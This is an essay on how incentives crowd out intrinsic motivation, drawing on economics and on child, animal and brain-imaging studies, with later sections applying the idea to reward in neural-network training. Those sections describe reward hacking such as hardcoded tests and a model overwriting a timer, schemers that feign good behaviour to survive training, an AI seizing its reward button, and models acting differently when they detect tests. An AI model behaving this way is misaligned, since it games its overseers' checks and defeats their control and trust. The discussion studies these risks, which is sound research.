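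A bonus gives the agent bad news about the task or their own ability only if two conditions hold. First, the principal must know something relevant that the agent doesn't, which is more likely at school or in a new occupation than in a standardised job. Second, the principal must be more inclined to offer a bonus when the task is unattractive or the agent is not very good at it. If principals instead tend to reserve bonuses for attractive tasks or able people, the agent infers good news from the bonus and intrinsic motivation rises, an effect called crowding in.

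These illustrative numbers do not come from the paper. An agent thinks a task has a 0.6 probability of being enjoyable and knows that the manager offers a bonus for 20 per cent of enjoyable tasks and 80 per cent of dull ones. Out of 100 tasks, 12 of the 60 enjoyable ones and 32 of the 40 dull ones carry a bonus. So only 12 of the 44 tasks with a bonus are enjoyable, compared with 48 of the 56 without. Doing an enjoyable task is worth 10 to the agent and doing a dull one is worth nothing. The effort subtracts 5, and the bonus adds 2.

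| | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the task is enjoyable | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| Expected enjoyment | 8.6 | 2.7 |
| Bonus | 0 | 2 |
| Cost of effort | −5 | −5 |
| Net value of working | +3.6 | −0.3 |

The agent works if there is no bonus but refuses if one is offered. An agent who did not consider the manager's reasons would keep the probability at 0.6 and value the work at +1 without the bonus and +3 with it.

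The illustration shows only the inference. It takes the manager's habits as given, although a sensible manager would stop offering a bonus that keeps people from working. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, the principal foresees the agent's reaction, and rewards may still help a little while they last but do harm when they end. If the bonus in the illustration were 3, the agent would accept, for a net gain of 0.7. If the money then ran out for reasons unrelated to the task, an agent who still thought the task was probably dull would expect to lose 2.3 by doing it, and would stop.

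Deci saw a similar decline after payment ended, and this version of the decline involves neither a frustrated need nor a change in how the agent sees itself. Bénabou and Tirole cite a survey of programmes to help people lose weight, stop smoking or wear seat belts, in which those who got rewards complied better at first but worse in the long run. They also cite a Swiss survey in which support for a nuclear waste site in people's own community fell by half when the offer included public compensation. Residents may have taken the offer as a sign of danger, but they may also have disliked being paid for what they considered a civic duty.

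The model fits the nursery school experiment less well. The children in Lepper's study already knew and liked the felt-tip pens, so they can't have learned much about drawing from an adult's offer of a certificate. Inference from the offer is therefore one of several causes of crowding out.

### What a payment does to a good name

Bénabou and Tirole's *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006) contains a different model, in which onlookers draw inferences about a person who does a good deed. AcaWiki's summary of the paper lists intrinsic, extrinsic and reputational motives for such a deed. Onlookers see the deed but not the mixture of motives behind it. Someone who gives blood for free probably cares about other people. Once the clinic pays donors, some of them come for the money, so onlookers can infer less about a donor's character.

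Another invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that half the people in a town are generous, and that 80 per cent of the generous and 10 per cent of the rest give blood without pay. Then 89 per cent of donors are generous. If payment leads 50 per cent of the rest to donate, and the generous donate as before, only 62 per cent of donors are generous. A person who gave partly for reputation now gains less of it, and may stop giving even though the payment is welcome.

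Bénabou and Tirole also include what they call self-signalling, in which donors are their own onlookers and do good partly to feel that they are good. This version is close to the self-perception account, but signalling to other people does not require the agent to hold any view of its own motives.

If payment weakens the reputation people gain from good deeds, it should encourage those deeds less in public than in private. An experiment with 161 Princeton undergraduates tested this. Each student could raise money for a charity by pressing two keys in turn for up to five minutes. Some students worked in private. Others had to tell the rest of the room afterwards which charity they had worked for, how much they had raised, and whether they had earned anything for themselves. Some students in each group also earned money for themselves at the same rate as the donation.

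| Average key pairs pressed for a well-regarded charity | No payment | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| In private | 548 | 740 |
| In public | 822 | 702 |

Payment raised effort in private but not in public, which is crowding out in a weaker sense. The fall from 822 to 702 in public was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that money made students try less hard when others would hear about it. The researchers checked whether students in public were already pressing as fast as they could, and found that this did not explain the result.

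The students worked either for the American Red Cross or for the National Rifle Association, which most Princeton undergraduates viewed unfavourably. An audience made no significant difference to the effort of unpaid students working for the National Rifle Association. This supports the idea that students pressed more in public to earn a good reputation, not merely to show how fast they were.

### How often incentives crowd out other motives

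Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reviewed fifty experiments and found crowding in less often than crowding out. But crowding in happened often enough that they treat incentives and social preferences (people's concern for others and for doing what is right) as substitutes in some settings and complements in others. These experiments are a poor guide to how often incentives backfire in general, because researchers tend to study situations where they expect social motives to matter.

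Two of the four mechanisms that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe concern social meaning, so the same fine can have opposite effects depending on how the authorities present it. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes argue that good design can turn crowding out into crowding in, and the fine in Asnières may be an example.

Some incentives backfire without conveying any message. MIT's teaching notes *Why incentives can backfire* (2017) discuss the two models alongside an older one by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which stronger incentives draw effort towards the wrong activities. A teacher whose pay depends on test results may spend all her time on tests and neglect social skills. This can happen even if she reads nothing into the bonus and cares about her pupils as much as before. Worse results under an incentive are therefore not enough to show that crowding out has occurred.

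### What an agent needs in order to react this way

To draw an inference from an offer, an agent only has to notice the offer before it acts, be unsure of something that the person making the offer probably knows, and have some idea of when people make such offers. Bénabou and Tirole assume fully rational agents with no emotional reaction to control. A short computer program with no feelings or need for autonomy could do the arithmetic in the illustration and would turn down the bonus. For the effect on reputation, the agent must also have some stake in what onlookers think.

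The claim that trained networks lack the human causes of crowding out is therefore weakest for one of those causes, the social meaning of a payment. A language model receives the offer in its prompt, and its training text contains many cases of people paying extra to get unpleasant work done. It might treat a generous bonus for an easy-looking task as a sign that something is wrong with the task, and change its response. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether models do this. Even if they do, the change might not last, because a model that begins a new conversation with no record of the old one has no offer to interpret, whereas the parents in Haifa remembered the fine after it was removed.

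A weight update does not give the model an offer to interpret, since the model need not see the training reward. A parent in Haifa could wonder why the manager had chosen a fine and what the choice implied about her, but a model cannot wonder why a developer rewards a behaviour if it has no information that the developer does. If the prompt supplied that information, the model would be responding to an offered incentive rather than to the update.

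## Animals, small children and brain imaging

Deci's students and Lepper's nursery school children could feel controlled and had at least some idea of why they did things. To test whether crowding out requires these abilities, researchers need learners who lack them. Monkeys and very young children come closest, although it is hard to tell exactly what either group lacks.

### Monkeys and a mechanical puzzle

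Harlow, Harlow and Meyer (1950), in *Learning Motivated by a Manipulation Drive*, gave eight rhesus monkeys a puzzle with several fastenings that had to be undone in order. For twelve days, four monkeys found the puzzle assembled, while the other four found it already taken apart. The first four opened it even though this brought no food, got better at it, and easily outperformed the others when all eight faced the assembled puzzle. The researchers concluded that monkeys have a drive to manipulate objects that doesn't depend on hunger.

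They then added food to the puzzle. On the behaviourist view, this should have helped, but the practised monkeys tended to do worse.

The result is suggestive but weak. It rests on four animals, with no comparison group of equally practised monkeys that continued without food. Psychologists usually test for crowding out by measuring behaviour after the reward has gone. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* explains that economists also count cases where a reward reduces a behaviour while it is still on offer. The monkeys' result could fit only the economists' definition, and even then it concerns how well they solved the puzzle rather than how much they wanted to. Excitement about food may cause a monkey to make mistakes on a task it still enjoys.

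### Toddlers who help and three-year-olds who share

*Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2008) came much closer to the psychologists' test. An adult at a desk dropped something, such as a pen, and reached for it without success. The child could help by handing it back. With one group, the adult held out a toy cube while reaching and said "For this, you get a cube" when the child helped. The cubes worked a machine that jingled, which children of this age like. The adult thanked and praised a second group and gave a third no response.

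Once a child had helped five times, the adult stopped giving cubes and praise. Each child then had nine more chances to help, but now had to leave an attractive musical toy to do so.

| Earlier response to helping (12 children each) | Share of the nine later chances on which children helped |
|---|---|
| Toy cube | 53% |
| Praise | 81% |
| No response | 89% |

The children who had earned cubes helped significantly less than either of the other groups, which did not differ reliably from each other. The groups were small, and the result applies only to willing helpers, because children who didn't help five times never reached the second stage. Only two of the 36 children stopped helping completely, both from the group that had earned cubes. *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas* (2024), a replication with four-year-olds, found that no rewarded child stopped helping. This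 is consistent with the original result, which was that children helped less often after earning cubes.

*Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds* (Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello, 2016) reports two studies with 48 children each. A child and a puppet pulled a rope together to release marbles, but the child got three and the puppet got one. In the first study, the puppet offered some children a small gift for handing over a marble, praised others for it, and accepted the marble from the rest without comment. After three rounds the gifts and praise stopped, and the researchers observed how the children shared in three situations.

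Children who had received gifts shared fewer marbles than the other two groups. They also shared less in situations where nobody had ever rewarded them. When an adult handed the child three dice and the puppet one, no child in the gift group shared a die, while children in the other groups shared about a quarter of the time. When each child got six stickers to keep or share, five of the sixteen in the gift group kept them all, compared with one of the thirty-two in the other groups.

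The children in the first study may have shared less partly to retaliate against the puppet for becoming mean, but retaliation cannot explain the whole effect. In the second study, an adult who took no part in the game gave the gifts, so the children had no reason to retaliate against the puppet. Rewarded children again shared fewer marbles, but this time the difference among the groups fell just short of statistical significance. They almost never shared dice. They gave away about as many stickers as the others did, but only after more requests.

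Warneken and Tomasello regard their result as initial evidence that crowding out does not require abstract social reasoning. This seems right, since a child of 20 months is unlikely to wonder what the offer of a cube implies about picking up pens, or to review why she helped in the past and revise her opinion of herself. A loss of autonomy could still explain the result, because a child may not need a theory of her own motives to find a reward controlling.

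### A stopwatch game in a brain scanner

Brain imaging might show how payment changes the value a person places on an activity, though it cannot provide a learner without a self-concept. In *Neural basis of the undermining effect of monetary reward on intrinsic motivation*, Murayama, Matsumoto and colleagues (2010) had adults play a game in which they tried to stop a stopwatch at exactly five seconds. One group earned money for each success in a first session and nothing in a second. A control group played both sessions without payment for successes. When people could choose whether to play, the paid group played less often than the controls.

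The researchers also measured activity in the striatum, a deep brain structure that responds to rewards and helps people learn which actions are worth taking. The difference between its responses to success and failure was larger in the paid group than in the control group while payments continued, and smaller after they ended. Activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex fell too. Murayama and colleagues concluded that a single valuation system combines the value of the money with the value of the task itself. They present the effect as a challenge to reinforcement learning theories, which tend to assume that more money always means more motivation.

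The finding links less play to a weaker response in the striatum, but it does not show that one caused the other. Any change in behaviour involves some change in the brain, and the response to success could weaken whether people played less because they felt controlled, revised their view of themselves, or found success without money a letdown. To test for cause, researchers would have to alter activity in the striatum directly and see whether people then played more or less.

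Later studies make the response harder to interpret. Albrecht, Abeler and colleagues (2014), in *The brain correlates of the effects of monetary and verbal rewards*, scanned 64 adults as they looked for differences between pairs of pictures. Some earned a euro for each correct answer during the second of three periods. Activity in the striatum was higher while they were being paid but did not fall below the control group's afterwards. The groups did not differ significantly in how many puzzles they solved. This is a weak test of crowding out because nobody could choose to stop. The researchers also doubt that the puzzles were interesting enough for payment to reduce intrinsic motivation much.

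In *Beyond the Undermining Effect*, Ayabe also used the stopwatch game, with 54 adults in three equal groups. In the first phase, one group earned money for each success, one heard applause, and a control group got neither. In the second phase, everyone played without rewards, with different experimenters and a different cover story. This time, activity in reward-related regions fell in the control group and held steady in the other two. Yet the people who had earned money chose to play less in their free time. In Ayabe's view, payment preserved people's enjoyment of the game but weakened their drive to play it. However, the participants' own ratings suggest that enjoyment declined in the rewarded groups and persisted in the control group.

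In *Diminished neural responses predict enhanced intrinsic motivation and sensitivity to external incentive*, Marsden, Ma, Deci, Ryan and colleagues found that people who spent longer on a task in their free time generally had weaker responses in the brain regions the researchers examined. A drop in brain activity alone therefore doesn't show that someone has lost interest, and the free-choice results remain the better evidence of crowding out.

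### Contrast, distraction and competing responses

Some simpler explanations would apply to animals as well as people. One is contrast, in which a reward seems worse after a better one. Crespi (1942), in *Quantitative Variation of Incentive and Performance in the White Rat*, trained rats to run along an alley for food. Rats that went from a large amount to a small one ran more slowly than rats that had only received the small amount. A toddler who has been earning cubes for helping might likewise find helping less appealing once the cubes stop.

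Contrast requires more than keeping track of past rewards. Suppose a learner estimates the value of an activity by averaging what it has recently received. If the activity is worth 4 in itself, an added reward of 6 raises the estimate to 10. When the added reward ends, the estimate falls back to 4, but never below the estimate of a learner that received no added reward. Behaviourists predicted the same pattern for Deci's students.

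The result changes if the learner compares what it receives with what it expected:

registered value = r − k(E − r)

Here r is what the activity provides, E is what the learner expected, and k is the weight it gives to a shortfall. With k at 0.5, a learner that expects 10 and receives 4 registers a value of 1. A learner that never had the added reward expects 4, receives 4 and registers 4. If each learner values another activity at 3 and picks whichever activity last registered the higher value, the first learner switches and the second carries on. The first learner may also stay away, because it cannot discover that its expectation is out of date without trying the activity again. Disappointment could therefore last without any reflection on motives. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that an expectation and a comparison are enough to push a learner's value below that of an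 unrewarded learner.

Contrast fits much of the evidence from children. Ulber and colleagues acknowledge that both of their studies broke the children's expectation of a gift. In the first, the puppet said outright that it would give no more, while in the second, the adult who had given the gifts left the room. They suggest this difference may explain why rewarded children gave away fewer stickers only in the first study.

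Contrast does not easily explain the results for praise, because praise also ended and neither experiment found a reliable drop afterwards. Perhaps praise matters less to small children than a toy does, or perhaps children miss a reward more when someone has offered it in advance. Contrast also cannot explain why Harlow's monkeys did worse, because the food was still there.

Distraction explains the monkeys' behaviour better. Food in a puzzle draws attention away from the fastenings, so performance can suffer even if interest in the puzzle is unchanged. The distraction should normally stop when the reward is out of sight. But in the sharing experiments, the gifts stayed in view in a transparent bucket until the end, and only the rewarded children had any to look at. Some of them may have been thinking about a new balloon or rubber bracelet when they needed to notice that the puppet had only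 one marble.

A response learned through rewards can keep competing with the original behaviour after the rewards stop. A reward strengthens whatever the learner was doing when it arrived, which may include more than the behaviour the experimenter had in mind. A monkey may learn to grab at the food, which gets in the way of undoing fastenings in the right order. A child may learn to watch the adult's hand and wait for an offer. Ulber and colleagues saw something like this in pilot tests, where children who weren't sure whether a gift was coming just waited, even after several rounds without one. The puppet had to announce that there would be no more gifts, because a child who is waiting for one doesn't share, even if she wants the puppet to have a marble.

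All three explanations could apply to a learning system with no self-concept. Contrast requires the system to form expectations about reward and respond when the reward falls short. Distraction requires it to have limited attention and be able to perceive the reward. Competition requires only that reward can strengthen more than one behaviour and that some behaviours exclude others. A neural network's possible answers exclude one another, because making one more probable leaves less probability for the rest.

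### Whether the effect needs human features

The toddler experiment is the strongest evidence here against the claim that crowding out needs distinctively human features, because it included a comparison group that never received a reward and measured behaviour after the rewards had ended. It suggests that crowding out, at least in this form, probably does not require developed self-perception or an understanding of social meaning. It does not rule out a need for autonomy, and the monkey experiment is too weak to do so.

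A defender of the claim can accept the simpler explanations and say that the toddlers did not show true crowding out. A child who stops helping because she is waiting for a cube may still want to help as much as ever. This reply keeps the claim true by restricting it to cases where a motive weakens, which leaves out other cases where a rewarded behaviour becomes less frequent than it would have been without the reward. The argument that AI systems are immune is then much less useful in practice, because a developer who wants a model to keep behaving in a certain way needs to know about both kinds of case.

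A longer test could help separate these possibilities. If contrast or waiting caused the drop, helping should recover as children got used to receiving no cubes. Ulber and colleagues found no sign that sharing changed over the three rounds with marbles or the three with dice, but three rounds may be too few for a child to stop expecting another gift.

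## Theory: what reward does to a network during training

The toddlers in Warneken and Tomasello's experiment could see the cube before they helped, but a network in training usually doesn't observe its reward. Distraction and contrast can't affect a learner that neither perceives nor expects rewards. Competition between responses still can, because reward may strengthen one response at the expense of another whether or not the learner notices it.

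### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" sounds like something any agent would want. His example is a robot that learns to tidy up while a person presses a reward button each time it puts trash in a can. When the robot succeeds, the computations in its network mostly concern trash and cans. The update makes similar actions more likely in similar situations, so the robot might become quicker to grab anything that looks like trash. Thoughts about the button did not help produce the action, so the update does not strengthen them.

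If the robot later learns what the button does, it could predict that pressing it once would lead to more presses, but Turner sees nothing in its training that would make it want this. A robot that reliably steers towards a tidy room might even avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to stop tidying.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can't have both. He accepts that training can produce such an agent, but denies that it does so automatically. It can happen if a network already chooses actions because it expects them to bring reward. When those actions do bring reward, the training update strengthens that way of choosing.

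The standard textbook describes reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical reward, and mathematicians have proved that some algorithms eventually find the behaviour that gets the most reward. Turner objects that these proofs rest on conditions that real learners don't meet. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table of how good each situation is and passes the value of a rewarding situation back to every situation that leads to it. A person who learned this way would discover that a drug on another continent is extremely rewarding and travel there to get it. Real learners would soon die if they tried everything they could do, and they never try most of it.

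Turner has since limited the argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions without predicting their consequences. He also corrected the original version's claim that reward reinforces whatever computations came before it. An update changes the weights whose adjustment would make a rewarded action more probable, and these are not necessarily the weights that produced it.

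If Turner is right about how reward updates a network, the causes of crowding out in humans cannot arise in a network that never perceives its training reward. Training reward is then more like the brain's reinforcement signal than like a wage. People may resent a manager who gives them a bonus, but they don't resent the reinforcement signal the bonus triggers in their brains.

The likeness to the brain's signal doesn't guarantee that existing dispositions survive. Addictive drugs act on people through that signal, and addicts often lose interest in things they used to enjoy. Turner's argument rules out one way that crowding out could happen, but it doesn't address what else repeated updates might do.

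### What "intrinsic reward" means in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning have long distinguished between a reward and the signal it produces. According to *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019), Singh, Lewis, Barto and colleagues treated rewards as events in the environment and reward signals as internal to the agent. Food, for example, would be a reward, and the brain's response to it would be a reward signal. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes their framework as dividing the environment into an external part, where the agent acts, and an internal part, which belongs to the agent's decision-making system. A critic in the internal part computes the signal from what the agent observes. In this framework, a wage is an external event, and the number that a policy gradient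 method uses is a signal.

The same field has a term, "intrinsic reward", that sounds like psychologists' "intrinsic motivation" but means something else. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward is intrinsic if the designer computes it only from what the agent observes during its lifetime. A common example is a curiosity bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching situations that are new to it, so that it explores. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) explains that designers either add such a bonus to the task reward or use it alone, and warns that psychologists use the term differently.

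Engineers use "intrinsic" to describe where the reward number comes from, whereas psychologists use it to describe why somebody acts. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) points out that a motivation can have an internal source and still be extrinsic. For instance, a student who does mathematics homework only for the grade may still feel a strong inner drive to finish it.

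A curiosity bonus changes a network's weights by the same rule as any other training reward. When designers add it to the task reward, the total is usually a plain sum:

total reward = task reward + β × curiosity bonus

Here β is the weight on the bonus. Raising the task reward doesn't change the bonus, so in Frey and Jegen's terms the designer has set B_PE to zero. The agent may still explore less, because a well-rewarded task takes time away from exploring. Because the designer has ruled out any effect of the reward on the bonus, experiments with such agents can't show whether offering an incentive would weaken an interest.

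### An illustration with one adjustable number

A small example shows what an update does to a disposition the network already has. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from an experiment. Suppose a network has just failed a test of its code and can either admit the failure, which is the good action, or hide it, which is the rival action. It admits the failure with probability

p = σ(w + c)

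where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The disposition to admit failures on this task is w, and c is the extra push from a cue in the prompt, such as an instruction to be honest. With no cue, c is zero. If w starts at zero as well, the network admits half its failures.

A policy gradient method moves w in the direction that makes a rewarded action more probable. For a reward of 1, the changes are

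- η(1 − p) after a rewarded good action
- −ηp after a rewarded rival action

where η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of each step. Consider a developer who rewards only honesty. At p = 0.5, each rewarded admission raises w by 0.5η. If a cue has already raised p to 0.95, each one raises w by only 0.05η, a tenth as much.

This looks a little like discounting. The cue is nearly enough to produce the admission by itself, so the update strengthens the disposition only slightly. This results from the arithmetic of the update and doesn't require the network to have an opinion about its own motives. But a child who discounts her interest in drawing lowers her estimate of it, whereas the cue only slows the growth of w.

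The difference shows up over a longer training run. Suppose the learning rate η is 0.1 and the developer trains on a hundred sampled actions, rewarding admissions and giving nothing for hidden failures. Averaged over how often each action occurs, w rises by ηp(1 − p) per sample.

| | Final value of w | Admits failures without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 50% |
| Training without the cue | 1.86 | 87% |
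| Training with the cue always present | 0.40 | 60% |

Lepper and his colleagues compared the children who expected a certificate with children who never received one. The equivalent of the second group here is the untrained network, and both trained networks are more honest than it is. Comparing the trained networks only with each other could wrongly suggest that the cue had damaged the network's honesty. For reward to crowd out the disposition in the sense that applies to the nursery school children, w would have to fall below zero.

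In this model, reward erodes a disposition only when it favours a rival behaviour. Rewarding the network for hiding a failure lowers w by 0.5η when p is 0.5 and by 0.95η when p is 0.95, so a single rewarded lapse has its largest effect on a network that seldom lapses. Because such lapses are rare, the average change per sample is small at first.

Few developers would reward dishonesty on purpose, but they may do so by accident if their grader can't distinguish a true report from a confident false one. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a language model to follow a written set of rules and then rewarded it for breaking some of them. The model learned one kind of rule-breaking more slowly because of the earlier training, but that training didn't prevent either of the two kinds they tested. The rewards eroded some, but not all, of what the model had learned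 from the rules.

Acceptable behaviours can also compete with each other. An action that earns a positive reward can still become less likely if that reward is below the baseline, which is usually the group's average. Suppose a network sometimes admits a failure plainly and sometimes adds a long apology, and the grader prefers the apology. Plain admissions earn a decent but below-average score, so they become rarer. A developer who counted only admissions would see nothing wrong, even though the network would be moving from honesty as such to a form of it that suits the grader. Something similar may have happened to the children who waited for a gift when they might have been sharing.

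The baseline also means that rewarding a network for something it always does in a certain situation may have no effect there. If a network writes eight honest answers and the grader gives them all the same score, none scores above or below the average, so the weights don't change.

The example greatly simplifies a real network by giving the disposition its own number. A language model's behaviours share billions of weights, so training it to write persuasive advertisements could also make it more likely to hide failures, even if no grader ever rewarded hiding one. Khursheed and colleagues found that rewarding rule-breaking often weakened a taught preference for American products and companies, though the rewards did not directly oppose that preference.

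The example also treats the effect of the cue as fixed. If the cue had an adjustable weight, it would increase by as much as w, and the network would learn partly to be honest and partly to respond more strongly to the cue. The network also has no beliefs about reward and makes no plans, so while the example can show that rewarding a disposition need not erode it, it can't show that networks never come to act for the sake of reward.

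### The end of training and the end of payment

Deploying a network after training differs from ending a person's pay, although both follow a period of reward. Deci's students kept learning after he told them there was no more money. Each unpaid puzzle was a new experience, and the striatum could register that success no longer brought a dollar. When a developer releases a network with fixed weights, rewards and learning stop together. The network cannot register the missing reward, and it would respond to the same prompt with the same probabilities a year later.

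A developer could imitate the withdrawal of a reward more closely by continuing the updates with every reward set to zero. In the simple contrast model of the toddlers' behaviour, a learner that expected more than it got came to rate the activity below its original value. Some policy gradient methods also include an expectation, since their baseline is the predicted reward. Suppose the network in the illustration admits 95 per cent of its failures and the baseline is 0.95. With every reward now at zero, every action scores 0.95 below the baseline.

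Out of a hundred sampled actions, the 95 admissions each lower w by 0.95 × 0.05η, and the five hidden failures each raise it by 0.95 × 0.95η. Each group totals about 4.5η, so the two cancel. The shortfall is the same whichever action the network takes, so on average it favours neither, although chance could push a particular run either way. By contrast, a toddler who finds that helping no longer earns cubes has other activities that never earned them and so can't disappoint her in the same way.

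A change in the prompt can look much more like a withdrawal of reward. Training tasks may contain signs of a grader, such as test files, that ordinary work lacks. The network that trained with the cue always present would admit 97 per cent of its failures with the cue and 60 per cent without it. The drop would resemble what happened in Deci's free periods, but it would occur because the network had learned less about how to behave with the new input, not because it had lost anything it was receiving. For the same reason, a model that can recognise tests may behave differently outside them even if it does not want reward.

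### Agents that plan

Turner's argument applies less clearly to agents that choose actions by predicting their outcomes. If they rank those outcomes by expected reward, they pursue reward by design. Jacob Cannell, commenting on *Reward is not the optimization target*, objected that an agent clever enough to foresee how an update would change it could also foresee the reward, and would normally pursue it. Turner answered that long before people knew about reward circuits, they noticed that indulging a vice strengthens it, and sometimes avoided vices for that reason. An agent might likewise avoid a reward that would change what it wants. He also said that the choice of algorithm would strongly affect which values an agent acquires.

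In *Reward button alignment*, Steve Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, describes a case in which he expects reward to become the goal. Developers connect a brain-like AI system's reward to a physical button on a wall. The system already understands the world fairly well, and its plans are guided by a value function, a learned estimate of how good each situation is. When it sees a person press the button, it immediately receives reward. After a few presses, seeing the button go down predicts reward so reliably that the system comes to want the button pressed, much as a person comes to want an addictive drug.

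The developers can then offer to press the button if the system writes a working app. They need a record of keeping such promises, or the system won't trust them. The system will also look for easier ways to get the button pressed, and Byrnes thinks a powerful one would try to seize the button. He calls the plan terrible and discusses it mainly because others might try it. The button has all the important features of pay, because the system knows about the offer, expects the button to be pressed, judges whether the payer is reliable, and cares about the task only as a way to get the button pressed.

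Byrnes contrasts this with feedback that the system cannot anticipate. For example, developers might pause the system after it sends an email, score the email, deliver the reward and then restart the system. For the system, the reward immediately follows sending the email, so the two become associated. Sending an email would then feel satisfying in itself, as swallowing food does to someone who is hungry. Byrnes doesn't consider this safe either, but the resulting motive is closer to intrinsic motivation.

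Whether a system of this kind comes to seek training reward therefore depends on whether it can perceive an event that regularly comes just before the reward. Training a language model on scores it never sees is more like the hidden feedback than the button. But a model that reads test files and descriptions of graders while it works can learn to associate them with success. Byrnes reasons from addiction in people and animals, and about systems nobody has built, so his argument is a reason to doubt that Turner's conclusion holds for every learner, but it isn't evidence about current models.

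### Whether training selects for reward-seekers

Paul Christiano raised a different objection in the comments on Turner's essay. He argued that once a system understands the world well, it will tend to get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by simply trying to complete the task. Training keeps whatever gets more reward, so he expects it to favour reward-seeking over time, however the individual updates work.

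Turner had already answered a version of this in the essay. Training that selects for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours seeking reward, the goal and red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their aim.

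But the tie holds only when reward exactly matches the task. Lukas Finnveden pointed out in the same discussion that when reward comes from human ratings, a model can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the rater will like. The disagreement is then about how often rewards during training differ from what developers intended, and whether the differences are large enough to affect what the model learns.

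Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris developed Christiano's kind of reasoning into what they call the behavioural selection model. They trace the consequences of each pattern of thought that might drive a network's actions, to find those that cause training to preserve them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation where the model originated, describes three families that would do about equally well:

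- fitness-seekers, which aim at reward, or at something close to it such as having influence on how the deployed system behaves
- schemers, which want some long-term outcome and seek high reward only to survive training and pursue it later
- kludges, which are collections of narrower aims, such as pleasing the user or passing the tests, that happen to add up to high reward

All three would behave alike during training, so differences in score can't determine which one emerges, but other factors might. Training may favour a reward-seeker because it needs only one goal for every task, and training strengthens a widely useful pattern more often. A schemer has to keep working out that good behaviour serves its long-term aim, and this extra reasoning might fade if training never requires different behaviour. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise, partly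 because developers can narrow the gap between intended and rewarded behaviour with techniques such as inoculation prompting.

Researchers have since put the argument into small mathematical models. Let q be the share of a network's answers that come from reasoning about reward. Those answers earn S on average, and the rest, which rely on skills specific to the task, earn L. The expected reward is

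R = qS + (1 − q)L

Training raises q only if S is greater than L. Suppose q and L each follow the same σ curve as before, with invented values of q = 0.01, S = 0.6 and L = 0.4. The push on q is then q(1 − q)(S − L), or about 0.002, while the push on L is (1 − q)L(1 − L), or about 0.24. The specific skill therefore improves 120 times as fast as q rises. L soon exceeds S, and training then lowers q.

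Now suppose the developer trains on 120 different tasks, each with its own specific skill, and the habit of reasoning about reward carries over completely from one task to the next. The pushes on q add up across tasks, while each skill improves only through training on its own task. The habit then spreads about as fast as any single skill improves, and may take over. Because the push on q is proportional to q, a habit that starts out rarer needs a wider range of tasks to spread this fast.

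The result depends heavily on what carries over between tasks, which the model assumes rather than derives. General skills such as careful reading also help with many tasks, and they need no thought about reward. It is also unclear whether reasoning about reward could succeed where the network lacks the skill to do the task. The model does give researchers something to measure, namely whether reward-seeking spreads between tasks more easily than the skills it competes with.

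It also has a form of crowding out that the one-number illustration lacks. The push on L includes the factor 1 − q, so as reasoning about reward takes over, the specific skill gets less practice and improves more slowly. The skill doesn't decline, but the network relies on it less and less, and the network's good behaviour comes to depend on expecting a reward.

### Turner's revision and his predictions

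Language models often cheat on coding tests, which led many readers to think that Turner had been wrong. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he separates two things that researchers have called "reward hacking". Reward optimisation means trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the reward function so that it always returns the largest possible number. Specification gaming means meeting the letter of a task in a way its designer did not intend, such as hardcoding the answers to a test. Turner's original claim was about reward optimisation, and he considers the reward hacking seen so far to be almost purely specification gaming.

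Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, towards rewriting its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. The experiment tested only for tampering, though. A model could also choose actions because they bring reward, without changing the reward function, and Turner concedes that nobody has a reliable test for that. If a model mentions getting a higher reward in its reasoning, it may mean only that it wants to do well.

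Commenters doubted that the division is so clean. One recalled a model that was asked to speed up a program and overwrote the timer to report zero seconds. That could be specification gaming, since the model met the letter of the request, or tampering with the measurement behind the reward. Another commenter preferred to treat the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, which would make overwriting it specification gaming, but agreed that borderline cases probably exist. A third thought that OpenAI's o3 did seem to want to solve its tasks, but that "the task" meant something closer to what earns reward than to what people intended.

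Turner also withdrew one of his arguments against reward optimisation, which he now thinks is more likely than he did in 2022. He had argued that reward could become a network's main goal only if thoughts about reward occurred early in training, and that the network would not yet have the concept. But a language model is pretrained on text about reward, reinforcement learning and scheming machines, so reinforcement learning may strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there. The model may also have learned the stereotype that clever AI systems pursue reward, and act on it once it represents itself as one.

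He still expects that ordinary training will not produce it, and he has set out what would prove him wrong. Someone would have to publish a result in which a system with reinforcement learning behind it met three conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it takes more reward without the finished task over the finished task without more reward, more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks.
- The preference comes from standard reinforcement learning, and not from instructions to maximise reward or from examples of doing so.
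- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it.

Turner makes a second prediction, which requires all this and evidence that the stories about AI in the model's reading were not the cause.

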